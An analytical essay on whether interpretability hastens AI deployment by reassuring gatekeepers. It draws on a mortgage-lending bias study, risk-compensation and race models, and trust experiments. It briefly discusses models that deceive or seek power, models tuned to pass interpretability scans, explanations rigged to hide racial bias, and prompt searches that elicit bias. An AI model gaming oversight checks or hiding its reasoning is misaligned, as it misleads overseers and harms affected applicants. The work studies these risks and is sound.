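# Does interpretability speed AI deployment by making systems seem trustworthy?

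## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a system's behaviour by what happens inside it. It is needed because nobody writes out the rules that a large language model follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and nobody can simply read off why the resulting program behaves as it does. Many researchers hope that interpretability will let developers find dangerous or unfair behaviour before a system reaches the public. There is also a worry that explanations, audits and claims of transparency may reassure the people who could have refused a system, and that powerful models may then go into use sooner and more widely than their real safety warrants.

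### A mortgage model under test

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to let a language model assess mortgage applications. It needs to check, among other things, that the model does not treat applicants differently by race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, ran a similar check. They made up 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical in everything relevant to credit and differed only in the applicant's name, one typical of White Americans and one of Black Americans. Gemma 3, a mid-sized model that Google lets anyone download, approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. In only 22 pairs did it approve one application and reject the other, favoring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10, which is about what chance would produce.

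A bank that ran only that test would have found no problem. Tripathy and Buckmann also examined the model's internals. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The gap between the average activations for the two sets of names grew from layer to layer until the final layer, which nearly eliminated it. The researchers then added that gap, multiplied by as much as forty, to the activations in the middle layers, a technique known as steering. This turned almost all of 32 approved applications with White names into refusals. Steering in other directions had much less effect.

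Steering the model that strongly does not show that it would discriminate in ordinary use, and steering produced no reliable reversals in Llama 3.1, a comparable model. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which another language model searched for instructions that would bring out the bias in Gemma. None of the instructions it found asked for racial bias, yet in the strongest of four runs Gemma approved 37.6% of White-named applicants and 10.0% of Black-named ones. In the weakest run, the gap was under two percentage points. Banks write their own instructions, so a real lender could trigger this bias by accident.

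### The four steps and the opposing path

With only the approval rates in hand, the bank would probably go ahead. With the rest, it might wait. The claim that interpretability speeds deployment is a claim about what such evidence does to such a decision, and it has four steps:

1. Opacity makes a gatekeeper hesitate.
2. An explanation, an audit or a claim of transparency changes what the gatekeeper believes about the system.
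3. The new belief changes the decision.
4. Deployment, and the revenue from it, comes sooner or grows larger.

A gatekeeper is anyone who can delay or refuse a deployment. Gatekeepers include the bank as the buyer, the supervisor who can object, the loan officer who can ignore the model's output, and the developer's own release committee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, adds investors and insurers, who can withhold money or cover. Gatekeepers see very different evidence. A loan officer sees reasons for one decision, while a release committee may see test results that no outsider ever will. *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (McKenzie, 2026) points out that banks, as buyers, are responsible for decision systems that they did not design and cannot see into. Assurance is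 evidence that someone produces to satisfy a gatekeeper. One common form is the system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks that the developer publishes with the model.

Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* covers both ends of the chain. He calls opacity a legal barrier to using AI in mortgage assessment, where the law requires explanations, and says that Anthropic, the company he runs, will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. This is a plan from someone with a product to sell, and the essay does not record what followed. Brundage and colleagues present the middle of the chain as a benefit, arguing that credible audits would enable wider adoption by giving buyers and investors better grounds for confidence.

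Every step in the claim has to hold, and the one about hesitation is doubtful. Banks already let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that firms began using mortgage agents, language models that help human loan officers, before any public benchmark for them existed. On the benchmark it introduces, the best commercial models reached an F1 score of 80.8% (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses). Lenders who go ahead without understanding a system have no hesitation for an explanation to remove.

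Interpretability tools can also reduce trust in a system. When an examination exposes a fault, the gatekeeper's confidence falls, and the bank delays the deployment or the developer repairs the model. Amodei's long-run hope is for something like an MRI scan for AI. He describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams worked out what was wrong, some with the help of interpretability tools. Access to a model's internals can also help developers repair it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) describes "control vectors", adjustments to a lending model's activations that counteract the influence of a sensitive attribute such as race. Exposing a fault can therefore also lead to faster deployment, since a repaired model may reach the market earlier than one that everybody distrusted, and the earlier release may be justified.

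### Ways of explaining a model

People often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion. Interpretability concerns a model's internal workings, while explainability means giving a person reasons for a particular output, often through a separate method applied afterward. A loan rejection letter that cites low income gives the borrower an explanation, but that explanation is faithful only if it matches what the model actually computed. *GFGE* (2026), which defines the two terms separately, warns that neither guarantees fidelity. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) adds that plausible explanations for wrong reasons do not make a model safer. Transparency concerns whether outsiders can inspect a model's design, data or parameters.

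Language models can also write their own explanations, which can help predict their behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other models predicted a language model's behavior with and without its stated reasons. For the best performers, including the reasons corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

Feature attribution splits a model's output into contributions from each input, such as income or age. One widely used version, SHAP, takes its arithmetic from game theory. It measures how far the output moves when an input becomes known, averages that over the orders in which the inputs could arrive, and produces contributions that add up exactly:

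prediction = average prediction + sum of the contributions

If the average applicant has a 22% risk of default and this one scores 40%, SHAP might assign +10 points to a low income, +12 to the size of the loan and −4 to a long time in the same job. LIME, another common method, creates many slightly different versions of the application and fits a simple formula to the model's scores for them.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, show how this can go wrong in lending. They built a credit model on 32,581 loan applications, computed SHAP and LIME attributions, and had a small language model turn the numbers into prose. The two methods largely agreed on which inputs mattered but not on their order. In one case that Pratama and Tseng audited, the written rationale listed three factors as raising the risk when the attributions had scored them as lowering it. One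 case with a small model doesn't show how often this happens, but their reason for concern still holds. Readers prefer prose to tables, so a wrong written explanation does more damage than a wrong table. Explanations can also be made to deceive deliberately. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), who work at the lab of a company that sells AI explanations, describe in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* an experiment in which researchers trained a model to decide by race and rigged it so that SHAP credited a harmless input instead.

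A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept off a model's activations. To build one for the mortgage model, they would record its activations on many applications, label each application by the type of name, and test whether a simple formula can recover the label. If it can, the activations contain that information. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* uses a related measure, a single number for how strongly a concept such as race shows up at a given layer. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), the standing weakness of probes is that they find correlations without showing that the model uses the information. Steering goes further because researchers change the activations and observe the output.

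A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates activations into a long list of possible concepts, or "features", only a few of them active at a time, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. The rebuilding always loses some information. Anthropic developed the approach for language models after finding, in Amodei's account, that most single neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The company found over 30 million features in one commercial model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may hold a billion or more.

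In the mortgage study, sparse autoencoders at four layers found no race-related features, although steering had shown that the race signal could overturn decisions. A bank that relied on the autoencoders alone would have taken false reassurance from a genuine interpretability tool. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) offers a likely reason. The method works well for surfacing concepts nobody thought to look for, but poorly for acting on concepts the investigator already has in mind. Race is a concept that someone investigating lending would already have in mind.

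### Tests and audits

The matched applications were a behavioural test, which examines only what a model says and does. Steering, probes and sparse autoencoders belong to white-box analysis, which reads or changes the model's internal activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies testers' access in a similar way. Black-box access lets testers only ask questions and see the answers, white-box access lets them examine the whole model, and grey-box access falls somewhere between. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation and internal test results. The paper argues against relying on behaviour alone because testers see only the situations they thought to try, and a developer who knows the test can tune the model to pass it without fixing the flaw.

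Behavioural tests still have solid advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that their results are faithful by construction, since they record what the system does, and that they work on models of any design. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit.

Casper and colleagues use "audit" broadly, to mean a structured evaluation of how well a model and the methods behind it meet set criteria. Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which an independent party with secure access to non-public information checks the developer's safety claims and evaluates its systems and practices against standards. Most audits fell well short of that in December 2025, when by their account most outside evaluators had only black-box access. So "audited" can describe a few weeks of queries or a long inspection from within. The term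 has been similarly ambiguous in finance for decades, because the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise less.

### Warranted and unwarranted trust

Trust is a person's or institution's belief that a system will perform well and do no unacceptable harm. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) give the example of a loan officer who follows a computed credit score and risks the borrower defaulting. Her trust is warranted if the model's real quality causes it. One can test this by measuring her trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If she trusts the score because the screen looks professional, her trust will not change, and it is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good.

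Distrust can also be warranted or unwarranted, and an honest explanation of a bad model should increase distrust. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) calls the proper aim "appropriately calibrated trust", which may mean less trust. Reliance is distinct from trust. It means acting on a system's output, and overreliance means acting on that output when it is wrong. A loan officer may rely on a score she doubts because her employer expects it, so a change of belief need not change a decision. Safety-washing means presenting work as a safety gain when it mainly improves a product's or a company's image, and it aims to create unwarranted trust. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, is among those who have made this criticism of interpretability research.

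Faster deployment is not bad in itself. Michelle Bowman, the top regulator at the US Federal Reserve, holds that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should choose their own uses for it, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman: AI can expand credit access*. On that view, delaying a sound model keeps creditworthy people from getting loans. Amodei wants governments to have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The two positions are compatible because whether speed is good depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do and to whom. A bank can withdraw a bad mortgage model, though the applicants it wronged still bear the loss. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon harms people who never chose to use it. If a gatekeeper is refusing a good system out of unwarranted distrust,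 an explanation that speeds its approval corrects an error. The concern applies only when trust in a system increases more than its reliability does.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence on whether opacity makes people hesitate to adopt AI comes from the reasons firms and the public give for holding back, what the law forbids unless an explanation is given, and how fast opaque systems have spread anyway. Stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves, because a firm may cite opacity when the real obstacle is cost.

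Experiments can test whether explanations change how much people trust a system by giving explanations to some people and withholding them from others. The informative experiments also vary the quality of the model, since otherwise nobody can tell warranted trust from unwarranted. Technical tests of the tools also matter because they show whether an explanation gave people good reason to change their minds.

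Showing that interpretability affected a decision requires records of what people did, such as whether a loan officer followed a wrong score, or whether a release committee cited an interpretability finding and would have decided otherwise without it. The effect on the timing and scale of deployment is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. Sales of explanation software show that buyers will pay for assurance, but not that they would have delayed deployment without it.

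Evidence for the opposing path would be cases in which a finding from inside a model stopped, delayed or changed a release, preferably a finding that behavioural tests had missed. Such cases are likely to be undercounted, because companies usually don't make it public when they call off a launch.

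## Arguments and simple models for and against the claim

### False confidence

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, published a reply to a list of twenty ways interpretability might make AI safer. He argued mainly that other methods would work better for most of those purposes. He also argued that interpretability research could do harm, partly by giving people a false sense of control.

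He used himself as an example. He had once spent five hours studying how a small mechanism inside language models works, and came away feeling that he understood far more than he did. He argued that researchers make the same mistake with their tools, and cited tests in which most methods for highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision were misleading. Even a correct finding may be ambiguous. If part of a network responds to pictures of guns, the network may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognizing guns.

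He charged that some safety research is safety-washing, meaning that it serves to legitimize the big laboratories' work on more capable models. He also thought interpretability was judged too leniently. Researchers had recently broken the safeguards of leading chatbots without looking inside them, and he suspected that the same result from an interpretability team would have caused far more excitement. More broadly, he objected that interpretability supports the idea that companies must build dangerous systems and then make them safe, when they could choose not to build them. He noted that nuclear weapons are still dangerous even though people understand how they work.

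These arguments are about what people believe. Charbel-Raphaël gave good reasons to expect people to be overconfident in a model whose internals someone has examined, but gave no example of a company releasing a model sooner because of that overconfidence.

Around the end of 2024 he reviewed the post and assigned probabilities to his old claims. He gave 70–90% to each of his claims about a false sense of control and safety-washing. As evidence he quoted the researcher Stephen Casper on the reception of sparse autoencoders, which had prompted a viral claim that interpretability would soon be solved and at least one policy memo that called safety advocates silly on the grounds that it already had been. He withdrew the claim that the world was too poorly coordinated for researchers to publish any interpretability work, because he no longer expected published findings to make models much more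 capable. He also admitted that sparse autoencoders and simple probes had worked better than he expected.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, disagreed strongly with the original post. He argued that nobody can list the uses of a breakthrough in advance, just as people couldn't have listed the uses of electricity before they knew what it was. Charbel-Raphaël wanted systems that are safe by design, and Ngo replied that designers get there by understanding what goes on inside the networks. Ngo also distrusted arguments that people should avoid useful work because it might encourage others to do bad things. He accepted that such arguments can be right in theory, but said that in practice, insisting on a perfect option often gets in the way of a good one. His case is a strong answer to people who want the research to stop, but a release committee could still overestimate what the results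 show.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that Charbel-Raphaël's technical complaints would apply to any method for building well-behaved models. The concern about reassurance is just as general. Better training, stronger filters and longer testing all make gatekeepers more comfortable, and nobody takes that as a reason to avoid them. Interpretability would be different only if it were much more convincing than informative. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt gave some reason to think it is, noting that when researchers replaced parts of a model with their own explanations of those parts, the model typically performed worse than a far smaller one, even in cases the researchers had picked.

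### Amodei's case for opening the black box

Amodei saw a commercial opportunity in the reassurance that Charbel-Raphaël considered a hazard. In his April 2025 essay, he argues that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can set limits on how a model will err, and a few errors there could do great damage. He writes that interpretability could narrow the range of possible errors and overcome the legal barrier to using AI in mortgage assessment. Anthropic planned to profit from this, and he told competitors who disliked the plan to invest in interpretability themselves.

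Amodei considers wider use of AI beneficial and critics consider it harmful because they disagree about whether interpretability will provide a good enough understanding of AI systems by the time people rely on that understanding. They could still agree on every fact about how gatekeepers behave.

Most of the essay is about danger. Developers cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive or to seek power, and they can't rely on the model's own answers to find out. They learn how a model's safeguards can be bypassed only when someone succeeds in bypassing them. Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most such problems through interpretability by 2027. Amodei was willing to bet that the full scan he hopes for, which would work even on very advanced AI, would take five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.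 By his dates, companies could be deploying very powerful models years before they had a dependable way to examine them.

He called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, but he did not want governments to require scans because the methods were too immature to specify in law. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, arguing that democracies with a lead of a year or two could spend part of it getting interpretability ready.

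In a footnote, Amodei compares interpretability to an exam that the model has not seen, and warns developers against training a model on the results. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until the scan looks clean may only have taught it to pass the scan. The clean report could then give the committee that approves the release false confidence in a model that is no safer than before.

Another footnote suggests that interpretability could slow AI development. Amodei doubted that any slowdown was possible, given the money at stake, unless truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), he was publicly calling for slower development by September 2026, and the heads of other leading American AI firms soon backed him. They say they want to give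 safety research and institutions time to catch up, and they don't mention any discovery inside a model.

### Risk compensation

Interpretability could increase risk even if it worked. When people know an activity has become safer, they may do more of it or do it less carefully, which economists call risk compensation.

The classic case is car safety regulation. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths in the United States would have been 20% higher without legally required safety devices. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers had offset virtually the whole gain. His data suggested that regulation had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

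Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* attributed his result to poorly chosen measures, and found that regulation had reduced deaths once the model treated cars and motorcycles properly. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering gains were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the original model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

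These studies all used population totals, which cannot show whether a device made driving safer or careful drivers were the first to buy it. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State through the mid-1990s, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag. Careful drivers were more likely to buy airbags and antilock brakes, but neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips. They may be right, but they had no data on speed, and only 32 of the accidents in their sample involved even a possible injury, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

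Peltzman later called his study "primitive", in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and described the remaining dispute as one about how large the response is in particular cases. The history of car safety therefore gives no reason to assume that extra use will cancel a safety gain. It does show that when this happens, the people harmed may be ones who never benefited from the safety measure. Airbags did not protect pedestrians, and mortgage applicants may likewise gain nothing from a bank's greater confidence in its model.

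### One developer deciding how far to go

A small piece of algebra shows what the outcome depends on. *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) imagines a single laboratory that chooses how capable to make its AI and how widely to deploy it, combined into one number, C. The more safety work has gone into the system, S, the more likely the world is to survive a given C:

chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

If the world survives, the laboratory gets C + k, where k is how much more it values life without AI than a catastrophe. It picks the C that maximizes (C + k) × e^(−C/S), which is C = S − k, or zero when S is below k.

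With k = 1, chosen only for illustration, the laboratory deploys nothing when S = 1, and survival is certain. When S rises to 2, it deploys at C = 1, and the chance of survival drops to 61%. At S = 4, it chooses C = 3, and the chance drops to 47%. Each improvement in safety leaves the laboratory better off by its own standards but makes catastrophe more likely. If k were zero, the chance of survival would stay at 37% however much safety work anyone did.

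Now suppose that real safety stays at 2 but the laboratory believes it is 4 because of an impressive explanation. The laboratory chooses C = 3 as before, and the chance of survival falls to 22%. This false reassurance is far worse than a real safety gain that people respond to by taking more risk.

The results are this bleak because C has no upper limit. Air travel illustrates the effect of a limit. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and fewer people would die in crashes, so early safety work must have raised total deaths. But once an airline flies about as much as it would if safety were no concern, further safety improvements save lives. *Notes on risk compensation* therefore predicts that compensation will be only partial in most cases, but strong where fear of an accident keeps activity well below the level people would otherwise choose.

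One commenter objected that AI laboratories were not holding back much, so safety work could not loosen their restraint. The author agreed that this was largely true at the time but thought it might change. The 2026 calls for slower development suggest it could. If companies do slow down, there will be more restraint for a persuasive safety finding to undo than there was in 2024.

### Rivals in a race

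Competition gives developers another reason to respond to a safety gain by moving faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes one of several models by Oxford political scientist Robert Trager and co-authors in which developers trade safety against performance. In this model, a breakthrough makes every system safer at a given level of performance, but firms respond by building riskier systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole gain. Firms that are already at the limit of what they can build can't respond this way, so the gain remains. Small safety improvements therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already near that limit, while careful companies can still give up some caution to compete.

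In that model, total risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the rule that decides who wins the race takes a particular form. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination highly unlikely in practice.

The conditions are different in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), where two states race to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy a version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster costs both sides 1. Losing the race costs something between 0 and 1, depending on how hostile the two are. In one worked case with fairly low hostility (0.3), the outcome depends on the chance that a full-power deployment causes a disaster:

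- Above about 20%, neither side ever deploys at full power in the safest equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone).
- Between about 17% and 20%, they do so only if the state that is behind catches up.
- Below about 17%, they always do.

Engineers who cut the risk from just over 20% to just under 17% would make a disaster more likely overall. If they reduced the risk further, total risk would start to fall, because both sides would already be deploying at full power. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they are willing to deploy at full power while the system is still quite unsafe.

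An audit may also reveal to rivals how strong a competitor's model is. In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), each state has a fixed research capability, and whatever it puts into safety is subtracted from its performance. States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less hard if the gap is large, or cut safety to win if it is small. On balance, knowing each other's capabilities lowers the risk, except where a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

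Safety research has a more favorable effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. The further the better model gets ahead of that threshold, the greater the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to hold back together. A low risk of disaster makes it harder, and if the risk is low enough, they can only race. Interpretability would therefore favor restraint if it sped up safety research. But if it merely persuaded both firms that disaster was unlikely, they would keep racing, as they do when the risk is low.

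People do not always follow equilibrium strategies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of personal risk, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. A developer that is behind may therefore be especially tempted to treat a favorable interpretability result as permission to release.

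None of these models includes interpretability itself or an outside party who can stop the developers. They treat safety as a single number that the developers usually know. The models still help identify when a safety gain is likely to backfire, namely when fear of an accident was holding developers back and the gain is large enough to end their caution but too small to make the resulting system safe.

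### The break-even point

A simpler calculation covers ordinary deployments, in which harm comes from many separate faults:

harm = volume of deployment × fault rate × loss per fault

Suppose interpretability removes a fraction d of serious faults and increases deployment by a fraction a. Harm is then multiplied by (1 + a)(1 − d), so it falls only if a is less than d/(1 − d). If the tools remove 20% of faults, deployment can grow by 25% before harm returns to its original level. If they remove half, deployment can double. If they remove none, any extra deployment adds harm. Estimating d requires technical tests, while estimating a requires adoption records.

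To use invented numbers, suppose the bank's model handles 100,000 mortgage applications a year and makes a serious error in 1% of them, and each error costs $5,000. That is 1,000 errors and $5 million of harm a year. Now suppose interpretability cuts the error rate to 0.8%. If the bank then handles 110,000 applications a year, harm falls to $4.4 million, but if it handles 150,000, harm rises to $6 million.

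The formula treats the extra applications as no more dangerous than the old ones. That is doubtful, because Amodei hopes interpretability will open up precisely the uses where mistakes do the most harm. If the bank handled 110,000 applications but the average loss per error rose by a fifth, harm would be about $5.3 million, which would erase the apparent gain. The value of d must also account for any checks the bank drops because it feels safer. If a tool finds some faults but replaces a test that found more, d is negative.

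### Benefits and the value of time

If we count only harm, every deployment looks bad, because a bank can avoid errors by assessing nobody. The table therefore includes a benefit for each application, set first at $60 and then at $30, and subtracts the harm.

| Case | Errors | Harm | Net value at $60 | Net value at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before interpretability | 1,000 | $5.0m | +$1.0m | −$2.0m |
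| 20% of faults removed, volume up 25% | 1,000 | $5.0m | +$2.5m | −$1.25m |
| 20% of faults removed, volume up 50% | 1,200 | $6.0m | +$3.0m | −$1.5m |
| No faults removed, volume up 50% | 1,500 | $7.5m | +$1.5m | −$3.0m |

At $60 the model was worth using from the start and the bank was too cautious, so even worthless explanations help if they lead the bank to use it more. At $30 the model does more harm than good in every row, and the bank should not use it. Interpretability reduces the loss when it removes faults, but it also makes it easier for the bank to keep using the model.

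Totals like these also don't show who gains and who loses. The bank and its successful borrowers may collect most of the $60, while the people it wrongly rejects bear much of the harm. A lender that counts only its own gains and losses will approve too many AI systems.

The benefits of releasing a model sooner can outweigh the added risk. Suppose a release committee, reassured by interpretability results, skips the last three months of testing, and the model brings $1 million of net benefit a month. Early release gains $3 million. If the skipped testing had a one-in-ten chance of catching a fault that would cost $20 million, skipping it loses $2 million on average, and releasing early is the better choice. If the fault would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $5 million and the committee should wait.

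A developer's eagerness to deploy is a poor measure of how much everyone else would value earlier deployment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience for future gains, harm that falls on others, and competition with rivals. The public may share the impatience, particularly if the model would help to cure diseases. But it gains nothing when a developer ignores harm to others, and it often gains little from one company finishing before another.

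For the most dangerous models, volume is a poor measure of exposure. A single user who builds a biological weapon could cause most of the damage the model ever does, so limiting the number of users offers little protection. Delay is also worth much more. If a disaster would cost a trillion dollars, three months of testing with a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing it would be worth $10 million, over three times what the early release would gain.

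## Experiments on how explanations change trust and use

These calculations all assume that people respond to evidence about how a system works. Researchers have tested that assumption many times, usually by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers from an AI. An explanation that helps people judge the answers should make them accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, while one that only reassures them will make them accept more of both.

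### Explanations written by language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT and noted what made them believe or doubt it. They then gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

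Without links, the supporting paragraph raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The paragraph also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong, they wanted to ask one 65% of the time without the paragraph and 28% of the time with it. The drop for right answers was about the same size.

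Whether explanations like these do more good than harm depends on how often the system errs and how harmful its errors are. Suppose they raised acceptance by the same amounts, 11 percentage points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, in a system that was right 95% of the time. They would then do more good than harm unless accepting a wrong answer was more than about 45 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Accepting a wrong restaurant tip is far below that threshold, but wrongly concluding that a powerful model is safe could be far above it.

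*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. Across two experiments, 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right. The researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and counted how often a person had given the right one the higher chance. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' usual explanations scored about 59% or 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. These probabilities contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

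Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Changing the wording helped more. When Steyvers and colleagues matched phrases such as "I am not sure" to the model's internal probability, people judged more accurately how likely its answers were to be correct. They still didn't answer more questions correctly, because most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answer. Someone deciding whether to adopt a model can make better use of such doubt than a quiz player can, because they can reject the model, as a bank can decline to buy one it distrusts.

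An explanation can increase reliance without being written to persuade. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a set income. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Only the neutral explanations clearly raised reliance, although the researchers had expected it to rise with persuasiveness. The extremely persuasive explanations did little except slow people down. Accuracy was about the same in every group. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

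In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that high-school graduates could follow but mostly couldn't solve. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. Other groups also saw the model's full step-by-step reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides.

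The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Its figures support this only weakly for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, and don't support it for reasoning traces. People who read the reasoning traces accepted many more right answers than the group without explanations and almost as many wrong ones, so on balance the traces helped them. Only two-sided arguments clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, to 46.9%. Each group had 25 people, so any of these differences could shrink in a larger trial.

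The participants' preferences are a poor guide to which explanation to offer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 56.5% of the time, so a company that chose by user satisfaction would have chosen the one-sided argument, even though it let the most errors through.

### Showing people the inside of a model

All of those explanations were text that a model wrote about its answer. Researchers have tested interpretability in the strict sense much less on people. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, notes that almost all the evidence on how people read such output comes from methods that do not examine a model's internal mechanisms.

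*Neural Transparency* (2025) is the closest to a direct test. Eighty Americans wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Before chatting with it, about half saw a colored chart of the personality their instructions had produced, including how flattering, toxic or prone to making things up the chatbot was likely to be. The researchers computed the chart by comparing the model's average activations, much as Tripathy and Buckmann did in the mortgage study.

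People who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7 after ten minutes of conversation, compared with 5.13 for people who hadn't. They liked the chart and wanted to use it again. But they felt no better able than the others to predict unintended behavior, revised their instructions no more often, and ended up with chatbots that had much the same traits.

The chart seems to have reassured people without giving them insight, but the evidence is weak. The difference in trust was barely statistically significant, and the other nine comparisons were not significant. The group with the chart also started out slightly more trusting, and the growth in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The chart did warn at least one participant, who had asked for honesty, saw that the chart did not show it as a priority, and then watched the chatbot give false information.

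### What earlier experiments found

Studies that predate chatbots found the same pattern. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some saw a simple model whose workings were visible, and others saw a black box. People who saw the simple model could predict its output better, but they did not follow it more closely when it was right. They were also worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. Bansal and colleagues (2021), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

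An explanation may not need content to produce trust. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave some people explanations with no real information, and these produced about as much trust as real ones. Marusich and colleagues report a more recent finding by Danry and colleagues that deceptive explanations from language models can persuade people more than accurate ones.

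A biased model can mislead clinicians even when it explains its advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model cut that by 11.3 percentage points. When the same advice came with a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had driven it, the loss was 9.1 points, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. The maps often highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have exposed the bias. They did not make the clinicians noticeably more likely to accept bad advice, but a hospital that bought the system because it came with explanations would have gained very little protection from them.

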